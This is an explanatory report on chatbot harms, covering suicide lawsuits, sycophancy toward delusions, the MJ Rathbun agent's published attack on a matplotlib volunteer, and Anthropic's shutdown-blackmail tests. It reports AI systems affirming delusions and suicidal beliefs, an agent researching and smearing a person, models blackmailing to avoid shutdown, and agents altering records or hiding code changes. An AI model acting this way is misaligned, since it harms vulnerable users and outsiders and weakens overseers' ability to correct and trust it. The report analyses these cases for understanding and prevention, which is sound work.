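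The worked example shows why a second opinion from outside the conversation should help. A friend's agreement is real evidence if that friend sometimes tells you that you are wrong. Describing the same suspicion in the same words to a second chatbot is much less useful, because it may be just as sycophantic. If someone has no one else to ask, it is probably better to ask the chatbot without revealing which answer they believe, so that it has no opinion to agree with.

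Nobody seems to have tested whether second opinions help people in a delusional spiral. They can fail if the chatbot dismisses them. In one case in the logs, a user showed the chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew that contradicted the user's beliefs about AI sentience, and the chatbot dismissed them all. A second opinion is probably more likely to help if the user discusses it with the person who gave it rather than with the chatbot, and does so before coming to see doubters as part of a plot.

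## Deaths and lawsuits: can a chatbot cause self-harm?

Most of what the public knows about suicides after heavy chatbot use comes from lawsuits. The document that opens a suit, the complaint, gives one side's account, and the lawyers who write it choose which messages to quote. None of the cases below seems to have reached a trial. Suicide usually has several causes, so the realistic question is whether a chatbot can be one of them. (Anyone having thoughts of suicide can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland.)

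### The complaint over Christian Faith Madison

Christian Faith Madison, a 29-year-old mother from Alabama, died by suicide on June 9, 2025. Her family sued OpenAI in California a year later. According to the family's account, reported in Futurism (Harrison Dupré, 2026), she began using ChatGPT in December 2024 for e-mails and expenses. The family blames GPT-4o, the model used in most of the delusional chats that Moore and colleagues studied.

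Mondo's *Mlada majka izvršila samoubistvo zbog poruke od vještačke inteligencije*, a Montenegrin news report, gives more of the alleged history. Madison and the chatbot began to address each other affectionately. She told it about past trauma and psychological problems, and came to rely on it for emotional support. She then became convinced that she had a mission to fulfil a religious prophecy. The family alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly told her she was a prophet, and assured her she was not deluded when she worried that she might be.

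As her beliefs grew stronger, she withdrew from her family and friends and lost her job. In April 2025 she went into hospital after harming herself. According to the family, she told ChatGPT about this, and it described the crisis as a threshold she had crossed. She later came to believe that she had to die to be resurrected, and the family alleges that the chatbot affirmed that belief too.

OpenAI disputes the allegations and is defending the suit, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Told Woman She Had to Die*. The company offered its condolences, said that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical or psychological care, and said that it keeps improving its safeguards with mental health experts, according to *Pretresljiva smrt 29-letnice* in the Slovenian newspaper Slovenske novice. These statements do not establish what the chatbot wrote to Madison. The family says that ChatGPT confirmed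 her beliefs when it should have directed her to professional help. It is unclear whether the chatbot ever tried to do so, according to Mondo, but the full log would show whether it did.

The hospital stay matters most for judging the chatbot's conduct. Before it, someone might have taken Madison's messages for intense but ordinary faith. It would be very hard to defend ChatGPT if it kept affirming her mission after learning that she had been in hospital for self-harm, whatever had made her ill. But this would not prove that a better reply would have saved her, because the weeks after psychiatric hospital treatment are dangerous even for people who never use a chatbot. The short-lived GPT-4o update of April 2025 also cannot explain her whole decline, which lasted months.

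### Setzer, Raine and the suits over Gemini

Before his death, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a television character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* reports that Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group on Garcia's side, stresses that these included claims against Google and the founders. At that stage, a judge considers only whether the claims would succeed if the alleged facts were true. In January 2026 the parties announced a settlement with no admission of liability, so no jury will decide whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death.

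Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide the following year. His parents allege that it became his confidant and gave him information about suicide. They also say that OpenAI recorded the topics of the conversations and could have stopped them, as it blocks requests for copyrighted material (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*).

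OpenAI responded in November 2025 that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause Raine's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, adds that OpenAI accused him of breaking its terms of service, which forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI programmed it to act.

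Edelson's argument is stronger here. A company can expect some distressed teenagers to write to its chatbot about suicide, and a clause in the terms of service will not stop them. Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts are a more serious defence. They show that ChatGPT did not start his crisis, though it could still have made it worse.

Google faces a similar suit over the death of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida. He began using Gemini in August 2025 for writing, shopping and travel plans, and died that October. According to CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*, his family alleges that the chatbot acted as his sentient "AI wife", told him that federal agents were after him and sent him on violent "missions". On one, he allegedly drove to a site near Miami airport to intercept a truck that never came. The Indian Express' *Gavalas vs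 Gemini* reports that Gemini allegedly dismissed his doubt when he asked whether this was role-play. Google says that Gemini told him it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times.

This is an allegation of paranoia, which was rare in the chat logs. The claim over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, also involves paranoia. His estate alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. In both cases, the user allegedly trusted the chatbot while coming to fear other people, so paranoia does not always make people suspicious of the chatbot.

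The table gives the latest reported position of each case.

| Case | Defendants | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Setzer | Character.AI, its founders and Google | Settled, January 2026 |
| Raine | OpenAI | Open, among the coordinated California cases |
| Madison | OpenAI | Open; OpenAI disputes the claims |
| Gavalas | Google | Filed in March 2026; no ruling reported |
| Soelberg estate | OpenAI | Continuing in federal court, April 2026 |

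On February 3, the Superior Court's order *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped Raine's case with similar ones under one judge. Lawyers told the court in July that the number of suits could soon double from about two dozen to 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The coordinated cases were still open in late October.

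In November a second family's suit against Google reached federal court in California. The parents of a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina allege that Gemini, which she used on a school-issued laptop, drew her into an obsession and coached her in planning suicide (Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*).

Eight state attorneys general also filed separate suits against OpenAI on October 14, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). These suits could succeed where a family's fails, because a state can generally prove that a company misled consumers without proving what caused any particular death.

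### What the complaints have in common

Plaintiffs most often allege that the chatbot affirmed beliefs it should have questioned, whether delusions, as in Madison's case, or the conviction that life is not worth living. The plaintiffs in the coordinated cases allege both, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). An agreeable model can confirm hopelessness much as it confirms a delusion.

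Many families also say the chatbot took the place of other relationships. This is harder to establish from a log, since people who are already lonely have more reason to confide in a chatbot. OpenAI says Raine told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly sought help from people around him and been ignored. Even if that is true, ChatGPT could have made things worse by discouraging him from trying again. What it wrote about his family and friends therefore matters more than how many hours he spent with it.

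Finally, families allege that the chatbot failed to direct the person to help, or that the company failed to alert anyone. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, asked ChatGPT about ending his life at about 2:10 one morning in March 2026, according to his parents. He died 23 days later, and nobody had warned his parents. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that the family says he had no history of mental illness.

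Habib's case also weakens the idea that one bad model explains all the cases. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app on February 13, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. If Habib was using the ordinary app, he was talking to a different model by March.

OpenAI and Google both reply that their chatbots repeatedly directed Raine and Gavalas to help. That may be true, but a hundred referrals also mean that the system detected signs of danger a hundred times and the conversations continued. A hotline number does little good if the next reply returns to the story in which the user has to die. The courts will therefore need to consider everything else the chatbot wrote and whether the company should have ended the conversation or brought in a human.

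The similarity of the complaints is weaker evidence than it looks. Tech Justice Law alone had helped file a dozen suits against OpenAI before October, and the eight state complaints share large identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Lawyers also look for clients whose stories fit a legal theory they have already worked out. The chat messages, if genuine, are much better evidence because different users produced them without knowing of each other.

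### Why a count of cases cannot show cause

About 9 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. More than a billion people now use AI. If a billion users had the same rate as everyone else, about 90,000 of them would die by suicide every year even if AI had no effect at all:

1,000,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 90,000

That is almost 250 suicides a day, though the real number would differ somewhat because chatbot users are not spread evenly across ages and countries. Many of these people would have used a chatbot in their last weeks, just as they would have used a telephone, and some would have told it how they felt. The number of lawsuits, whether fifty or five hundred, therefore cannot show that chatbots raise the risk of suicide.

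By the same arithmetic, the small number of lawsuits doesn't prove that chatbots are safe. If chatbots raised the rate by 5%, they would cause 4,500 additional deaths a year, which nobody could distinguish from the other 90,000. If they lowered it by 5%, they would save 4,500 people a year, whose families would never know that a chatbot had helped. Either number is far larger than the number of lawsuits.

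The base rate alone would lead us to expect some deaths among users, but it does not explain why a chatbot would tell a frightened woman that she was a prophet. Families are right to treat such messages as evidence of a faulty product, though the messages and a death are not enough to show that the fault caused the death.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, from October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so the percentages amount to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

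These figures are rough because, as OpenAI warned, such conversations are rare and hard to detect. They count people who show signs of a crisis, whatever caused it, and many must have been in crisis before they opened the app. Without a comparable figure for people who do not use chatbots, the estimates cannot show whether ChatGPT attracts people in distress, causes distress or does neither. Even rare mistakes in handling such conversations would still affect many people. If the chatbot gave harmful replies to one in a hundred of the 1.2 million, that would be 12,000 people a week.

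According to a more recent OpenAI figure, reported by IBTimes UK, more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. Most of them are presumably not in crisis, but with use this widespread, people with mental health problems will probably keep consulting chatbots whether or not companies intend it.

### What would show cause

Timing is the first thing to check. If someone's suicidal thoughts or delusions began before they used a chatbot, the chatbot cannot have started them, though it may have prolonged them. OpenAI makes this argument in Raine's case. In the Madison family's account, the delusions followed months of everyday use, but serious mental illness can begin at 29 without any chatbot.

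If crises were more common among people who spent more time with a chatbot, that would be a warning sign too, though heavy use can itself be a symptom. The best evidence would come from comparing similar users who have different versions of a chatbot, as suggested earlier.

OpenAI may already have the data for this. If some users received the April 2025 update earlier than others, the company could compare how often the two groups showed signs of suicidal planning. Around a million users a week show such signs, so even a 1% rise would mean some 10,000 more people, while chance alone would usually move the count by only about 2,000. To study deaths, researchers would also have to link accounts to death records, with strict privacy protection. Because the update was brief, finding no effect would not rule out harm from months of use.

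Judging an individual case requires the full chat logs, which show who first mentioned suicide, whether the chatbot questioned or embellished the user's beliefs, and how it responded when the user disclosed a crisis. In Raine's case, the logs that OpenAI cites are under seal, so outsiders cannot judge whether his parents' excerpts or the company's summary represents the conversations more fairly.

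Plaintiffs can reasonably answer the statistical objections by pointing out that a court needs proof about only one person. They rely on familiar legal theories such as negligence and strict product liability, under which a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), Raine's parents argue that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. They must show that the defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in his death, but not that it was the only one.

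A jury can learn things about one person from a long chat log that no population study could show. But in suits over drugs and chemicals, American courts usually want evidence that the product can cause such an injury before they ask whether it did so in a particular person. It is unclear how far they will apply this approach to chatbot conversations. Proof that a chatbot harmed one person also doesn't establish that it harmed another. When a federal judge let the Soelberg estate's suit proceed separately from the state cases, he noted that whether ChatGPT caused the mother's death and whether it caused Soelberg's suicide are not necessarily the same question (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

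Cause would be easier to establish in the case of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026. Her death was not a suicide, where the alleged link is often despair, which is hard to measure. Her parents allege that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from her seizure medication and encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. If the allegations are true, each step would leave evidence: a plan in the chat log, a low drug level in her blood and a medical examiner's finding that epilepsy killed her.

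### Simulating a crisis

In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) tested models on simulated users in crisis. They started from 18 reported cases, three each of suicide, psychosis, depression, anorexia, addiction and homicide. GPT-5 then wrote variations for people of different ages, sexes and incomes, producing 2,160 scenarios. In each scenario, the user's messages followed the stages clinicians use to describe how a condition worsens.

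GPT-5, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 and Euryale each replied to every scenario, producing 157,054 turns of conversation. GPT-5-mini classified each reply after the opening turns, which only set the scene, by whether it made further harm less likely, more likely or neither.

| Judgement | Replies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Improves the situation | 74,022 | 53% |
| No change | 14,093 | 10% |
| Worsens the situation | 51,693 | 37% |

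Some models made matters worse in more than 70% of replies in certain high-risk scenarios. The models also tended to do worse with elderly users.

The alarming 37% figure is not the chance that a real person in crisis gets a harmful answer, because the researchers built the scenarios from cases that had ended badly and gave each model equal weight regardless of how many people use it. The judge also saw each reply without the conversation before it. Without that context, a kind reply can look helpful even if it endorses a delusion for the fiftieth time, and a blunt one can look cold even if it follows an hour of patient support. Nobody knows which of these errors was more common.

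The simulated users followed a script, as in the test by Sterna and colleagues, so the study cannot show whether good replies would have helped. Newer models may do better. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm far more often than GPT-4o did, though it did so less reliably in long conversations.

### When a chatbot helps

Maples, Cerit and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, for *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024). Thirty said, without being asked, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide.

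This evidence has the same weakness as the lawsuits. There was no comparison group, the students had chosen to use the app, and anyone it had harmed might have stopped using it or died before the survey. But the students' accounts should be taken as seriously as the families'. A patient reply at four in the morning, when friends are asleep and a hotline feels too frightening, quite plausibly gets some people through the night, and a chatbot that refused to discuss suicide at all would not give them that help.

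Chatbots probably help some people in crisis and harm others, and no one knows which effect is larger. Developers can still improve them, because the replies that seem to help differ from those described in the lawsuits. A chatbot can let someone express despair without agreeing that it is justified, and can encourage them to tell another person.

Help from another person may matter most when someone is in immediate danger. Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder, alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his belief that he was Jesus and kept up the religious story as he moved towards a suicide attempt. He survived because of a wellness check, according to IBTimes Australia's *Man Sues OpenAI After Claiming ChatGPT Fueled Belief He Was Jesus*.

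A company could arrange such checks itself, but it would have to choose carefully when. At the worldwide rate, about 1,400 of 800 million users would die by suicide in an average week. Even if all of them were among the 1.2 million who show signs of planning, the company would flag more than 800 people for each one who died that week. Sending the police to all of them would frighten many people and teach others to hide their thoughts. Telling the parents of a 15-year-old carries less risk in most families, and even a false alarm may lead to a worthwhile conversation.

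## Targeted harassment: a stalker's chatbots and an AI agent's attack on a volunteer

Harassment using AI can affect people who, unlike those in the lawsuits, never chose to talk to a chatbot. In Massachusetts, a stalker used chatbots as part of a much longer campaign against a woman he knew. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, apparently without anyone telling it to, published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code.

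### The prosecution of James Florence

James Florence Jr., an information technology worker from Plymouth, Massachusetts, spent 16 years tormenting women he knew. He pleaded guilty in April 2025 to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child sexual abuse material, and on July 23 a federal judge sentenced him to nine years in prison. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office (*Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years*), he targeted more than a dozen women through over 60 accounts on nearly 30 platforms. He impersonated them, broke into their accounts and posted fake sexual images of them with their home addresses.

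Between about September 2023 and July 2024, Florence also used at least three chatbots that posed as one of the women. They held sexual conversations with strangers and could tell them where she lived. He admitted this in the U.S. District Court's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), which makes the evidence stronger than for the untested claims about chatbots and suicide. An earlier release, the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Plymouth Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to a Decade Long Cyberstalking Campaign*, describes bots that could converse by text or voice. His nine-year sentence was for all of his crimes, many of which he committed without AI.

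The woman the chatbots impersonated received dozens of distressing messages and calls from strangers. Some threatened to send pictures of her to her colleagues or students unless she produced sexual images. It is impossible to tell how much of this the chatbots caused, because the threats followed pictures that Florence had posted months before he began using the bots, and the statement of facts does not show which later messages came from people who had talked to a bot.

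The statement does describe what the campaign as a whole did to several victims. One woman, who had considered Florence a close friend for much of almost 20 years, became nervous about going to the grocery store in case someone there thought they had talked to her online. Another was scared to walk home from work at night and wondered, "Who's watching me?" At sentencing, the prosecutor wrote that for these women "there was no safe space", the Plymouth Independent reported. The defence had asked for a 57-month sentence and stressed Florence's remorse.

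These thoughts were well founded, though they sound like paranoia. A man the women trusted was watching them. No telephone call could have reassured Florence's victims the way one ended the fake kidnappings. A harasser can therefore make someone fearful and suspicious for years without being persuasive or making them believe anything false.

### What AI adds to stalking

Florence had been harassing women since about 2008, long before modern chatbots existed. Most of the damage probably came from his persistence and from what he knew as a friend. But a chatbot can impersonate a victim to more strangers at once than a man could, and at any hour. Those strangers then frighten her by getting in touch, and some may believe she invited them to.

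This also makes the harm hard to stop. The victim cannot close a chat she is not part of, and may not know it exists. Florence had been in custody for ten months when the court sentenced him, but many of his victims were still hearing from people who had come across the material he created.

A chatbot may also influence the stalker. An American indictment alleges that ChatGPT told a man named Dadig to keep messaging women and to visit places where he might meet a wife, according to Court Watch's *ChatGPT told a violent stalker to embrace the haters, indictment says*. One of the women he allegedly stalked moved home, lost sleep and worked fewer hours because she feared he would turn up. If the claim about ChatGPT is true, the chatbot's sycophancy may have helped harm someone who never used it.

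Nobody has a good count of such cases. Mother Jones' *Grok’s Leering Pictures Are the Newest Version of an Old Problem* (2026) cites a UN Women report in which almost one in four women working as activists, human rights defenders or journalists reported AI-assisted online violence. This category is broad, and victims cannot always tell whether a harasser used AI. Fake pictures are clearly a large part of the problem. Hsu's *Generative AI-powered threats and harassment are becoming more traumatising* (2025) reports that Caitlin Roper, an activist who had experienced online abuse for years, was traumatised by threats that included realistic images of her own death, which a written threat would have left her to imagine.

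### MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh

Florence chose his victims and decided what to do to them, but an AI agent may have attacked Scott Shambaugh on its own. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a library for drawing graphs in the programming language Python. It is downloaded about 130 million times a month. He described the attack in four posts on his blog, The Shamblog, beginning with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

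Like many projects that accept code from the public, matplotlib had been receiving many poor contributions written by AI, so its maintainers required every contribution to have a human who understood the code. Some of the contributions came from agents running on OpenClaw, free software that had appeared weeks earlier. People install OpenClaw on their own computers, give an agent a personality and often leave it to work unattended.

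One such agent, MJ Rathbun, proposed a small change that cut the time for one operation by 36% in the agent's own test. But the matplotlib project had reserved this task for beginners. Shambaugh had spent longer describing the problem and its solution than it would have taken him to fix it, so that a newcomer could learn by doing the work. He closed the request with a note that the task was meant for human contributors.

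*Two Hours of War* (2026), a log published under Rathbun's name, records that the agent then searched his earlier contributions and found at least seven accepted changes of the same type, including one with a speed gain of only 25%. The agent accused him of hypocrisy on this basis, although he had closed the request for a reason unrelated to the size of the gain.

On February 11, the agent published an attack of about 1,100 words with Shambaugh's name in the title. The post accused him of prejudice and attributed the rejection to his supposed insecurity and fear of competition. It used personal information from elsewhere on the internet and presented invented details as fact. The agent also linked to the attack in a public comment on the closed request (Willison, 2026). In its log, the agent recorded the lesson that research can serve as a weapon and listed watching Shambaugh's response among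 its next steps.

This is not evidence that the agent felt anything, though it reads as if someone with a grudge wrote it. In many online quarrels, a rejected contributor accuses a maintainer of gatekeeping, and a language model trained on such text can write the same kind of accusation.

Within the same few days, the agent published an apology. The copy kept by Longterm Wiki begins "I crossed a line." The attack stayed online. Meanwhile, matplotlib's maintainers discussed the proposed change further and concluded that the gain was too fragile and depended too much on the machine, so they would not have accepted the code from a human either.

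The operator waited six days before contacting Shambaugh anonymously. In the account published on The Shamblog, the operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator's messages to the agent were usually five to ten words long, and when the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually told it to respond by itself. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and after the hostile reaction told the agent only to act more professionally.

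In this statement, the operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but probably meant "did not", since the surrounding text contradicts this. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

### Who was responsible?

In his last post, Shambaugh gave his own odds for three explanations and set out the evidence on each.

| Explanation | His odds | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt |
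|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acted alone | 75% | It was active for 59 hours, day and night, and wrote and researched faster than a person could; the operator denies ordering the attack | The operator is anonymous, and outsiders can see only what the agent did in public |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator could send instructions at any time and was slow to come forward | The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which does not fit a troll |
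| A human posed as an AI | 5% | People often pretend to be agents, and nobody knew of an earlier attack like this | The pace and style of the posts suggest software |

The activity data come from GitHub, the site where matplotlib's developers share their code. Shambaugh found that the attack appeared 8 hours into the 59-hour stretch of activity. The length of that stretch is strong evidence against a human pretending to be an agent, because a person would need sleep. It is much weaker evidence against an operator having ordered the attack, since sending an agent one angry sentence takes a few seconds and would leave the public record almost unchanged.

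Choosing between the first two explanations therefore depends heavily on whether the operator told the truth. The operator had good reason to play down any involvement, and someone who gives the denial no weight would probably put the two explanations closer together than 75 to 20. But the other evidence also slightly favours the agent. The operator had little reason to expect a post about a rejected code change to attract attention, and a malicious operator would have had little reason to allow an apology.

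The operator also published the agent's personality file. Its instructions were to hold strong opinions and not back down, but also to treat people decently and keep private information private. Shambaugh found no sign of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. Some lines have spelling mistakes and sound human, while others sound like AI. OpenClaw agents can edit their own personality files, so Rathbun may have written some of its own instructions. The operator did not know when two of the more combative lines were added. Shambaugh suspects that the operator wrote some of the file, the agent changed some of it, and nobody was paying much attention.

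A pure hoax became less likely once Shambaugh released the activity data and the operator came forward, but sceptics had good reason to doubt the story when it first appeared. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, published before either event, argued that nobody could know whether Rathbun was an autonomous agent or a human pretending to be one. Moltbook, a social network supposedly for AI agents, had just turned out to contain a lot of human activity. Shambaugh cites an early study from Tsinghua University that put the human share at 54%.

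A reader of Shambaugh's blog made a better case for scepticism. She thought the attack departed too far from the agent's usual tone and concerns. She suggested that the operator may have used the agent to play a role, taken the rejection personally and prompted a reply in character. Nothing in the public record rules this out.

In *The Scott Shambaugh Situation Clarifies How Dumb We Are Acting* (2026), the database engineer Jeremy Schneider objected to how people were discussing the case, including a Wall Street Journal report that the bot had apologised. He argued that the person who gave the software the power to publish without any editorial control was responsible. He is right, and this is compatible with Shambaugh's 75% figure, because a person can be responsible for what software does without having told it to do it.

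Shambaugh thinks that whether Rathbun acted alone matters less than many people suppose, because both possibilities are bad. Either people have a cheap and almost untraceable way to harass others, or software attacks people who obstruct it. The difference may matter little to the person under attack, but it matters a good deal for prevention. The threat of punishment may deter an operator who wants to hurt someone, but preventing an attack the operator never expected requires better controls on the agent. If Rathbun did act alone, people can also become targets when no human wishes them harm.

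### How much harm the attack did

Shambaugh reported no panic, paranoia or breakdown. He wrote that he could handle a blog post, but that terror was the appropriate response to what it might lead to. The agent attacked his reputation and tried unsuccessfully to shame him into accepting its code, which he had the power to reject. This does not seem to be a psychological attack in the strict sense, since impairing his mind was not the evident purpose.

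However, he was unusually well prepared. He already knew that an agent had written the post, so he did not mistake its author for an obsessive human who might come to his house. He had removed his personal information from the sites that sell it, and he had time to write a long reply within a day. The same 1,100-word post might have badly frightened a volunteer who knew less about agents.

The effect on his reputation is harder to judge. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. People who had read his account or the whole discussion were less likely to take its side. He regards this as proof that the attack worked, but people who comment on such stories are not a representative sample. Some who sided with the agent may also think that a project should judge code on its merits, whoever wrote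 it, without believing that Shambaugh is insecure or prejudiced.

Then the technology news site Ars Technica published a story about the attack that contained invented quotations from Shambaugh. According to 404 Media, an Ars Technica reporter who was ill and rushing to finish had quoted ChatGPT's paraphrase of the blog as Shambaugh's own words. Ars Technica withdrew the article the same day, and its editor apologised. The quotations were bland and did not support the agent's accusations, but they showed how quickly a false record can grow when people rely on AI to summarise what others have written.

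Shambaugh worried that an employer's AI might find the attack and report that he was a prejudiced hypocrite. There is no evidence that this has happened. The correction at Ars Technica worked because readers knew whom to complain to and the site had a reputation to protect. The agent had no reputation to protect, and its operator was anonymous.

### Blackmail in the laboratory

An agent that searches a person's past might find something more damaging than an old contribution to a software project. In 2025, Anthropic tested this danger in a simulation in which models could avoid being shut down by threatening to reveal a fictional executive's affair. Models from several companies resorted to blackmail, at rates of up to 96% (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals*). Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* stressed that no real people were involved and that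 the company had seen no such behaviour in real use. Anthropic later changed its training, and *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. This is a large improvement, but the result may overstate it, because the test is now famous and Claude misbehaved less in the original study when it stated that it was in a test. A later study on Anthropic's alignment blog found new failures in simulated workplaces, such as agents that altered records or hid a change to code.

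Better training by one company might not have stopped Rathbun. Its operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. OpenClaw agents can also run on open models, which people can keep using on their own computers after the developer releases a safer version.

### Incidents since February 2026

Agents have since harmed or endangered outsiders in other ways. In August 2026, Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026) described an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute had disclosed. In September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki forum and that the company had not disclosed it, according to MacDonald's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents* (2026).

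In these incidents, agents reportedly sent malicious files and took over a website, so neither is a clear parallel to a public attack on one person's character. They do show that Rathbun's case was not the only one in which an agent affected people who had never chosen to deal with it. The German incident is also a warning about attribution, because the public learned about OpenAI's agents from journalists, even though OpenAI is a large company with detailed records of its own systems.

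There is little evidence about trends in this kind of harassment. On November 14, the researcher J. Nathan Matias asked on social media whether anyone was collecting examples of AI agents used for harassment and intimidation. Matias (2026) expected both deliberate and unintended cases to become more common. Without a shared collection, it is hard to say whether Shambaugh's experience was a rare accident or a more common kind of case that drew attention because he has a popular blog.

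### Finding the operator and supporting the target

Shambaugh had nobody to complain to when Rathbun attacked him, because OpenClaw agents run on private computers and no company could switch Rathbun off. Shambaugh has called for rules that would identify AI agents, make their owners traceable and liable, and require platforms to enforce this. A sensible version would make anyone who runs an agent account register privately with the platform. GitHub could then have contacted Rathbun's operator on the first day.

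Registration would reduce the anonymity that also protects dissidents and people hiding from stalkers, so platforms would have to keep the names confidential unless a court ordered their release. The rule would also work better against careless operators than malicious ones. Florence used his professional skills to hide his identity, and a man like him would not register his chatbots under his own name.

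An easier safeguard is to make an agent ask its operator before it publishes anything about a named person. Several readers of Shambaugh's blog suggested something similar, including two who were building their own agent software. Rathbun could still have fixed bugs without approval while a draft about Shambaugh waited for a human to read it, which may matter to operators who use agents because they don't want to supervise them. If the operator had approved the draft, it would at least be clear who was responsible.

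Platforms also need to act on reports from victims. Twitter rejected a request to remove an account that impersonated one of Florence's victims, and in February 2025, months after his arrest, the account was still public. A woman whose stalker uses 30 platforms may have to describe the same humiliation 30 times. It would help if a platform that confirmed an impersonation could tell the others. They should still check the finding, since a stalker could file false complaints to get the victim's real accounts removed.

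Organisations can make it harder to single out one person. A software project can send rejections in the name of the whole team and direct complaints to a shared address that several people take turns reading. If one member comes under attack, a colleague can read the messages, save the evidence and pass on only what the target needs to know. The mothers at the dance studio in Arizona did much the same during the fake kidnapping call. These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it, because an agent can still find an individual's name in a project's public history.

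Whether a victim should answer in public depends on the attack. Shambaugh's detailed reply seems to have helped him, since readers who knew both sides were less likely to believe the agent. A woman whose stalker is sending strangers to her door may attract more of them by drawing attention to his posts. In either case, someone should save the evidence before it disappears. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, so that anyone could check what it had done. A stalking victim can give a similar record to the police.

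## RAND's assessment of induced psychosis as a weapon

Florence and the operator of MJ Rathbun were private individuals. A government has far more money and staff, and it may have opponents it wants incapacitated. RAND is an American research institute that does much of its work for the US government. Its report *Manipulating Minds* (Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer, 2025) examines whether a hostile state, or a future AI acting for itself, could use chatbots to make people psychotic on purpose. The report calls the condition "AI-induced psychosis", although it accepts that the evidence is too sparse to establish cause with confidence.

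### The cases RAND collected

RAND had no systematic data, so it gathered publicly reported cases, mainly from the news and databases of AI incidents. Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat* gives a total of 49 cases and says that about half of the people had earlier mental health conditions. The Iranian agency Mehr News' *روانپریشی ناشی از چتباتها چیست؛ چه افرادی آسیبپذیرتر اند* gives 43 and says more than half did. Neither total can show how common the problem is, because it covers only cases that journalists happened to find.

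Most of the cases were not fatal. According to Mehr News, people stopped taking medication, withdrew from others, changed in personality or ended up in psychiatric hospitals. Many believed they had a mission to save the world or a supernatural link with the AI, and some felt hunted or threatened. In most cases the problems developed from long, repeated conversations, some lasting hours.

A minority of the people in these cases had no known history of mental illness. They matter most for security, since people in sensitive posts have usually passed some kind of health check. But a news report that mentions no history is poor evidence that there was none. In Harvard Gazette's *what to make of ai psychosis* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous warns that such reports may leave out a family history of schizophrenia or delusions. He adds that people in these cases often stay up all night and isolate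 themselves, which can push someone with a genetic predisposition into psychosis.

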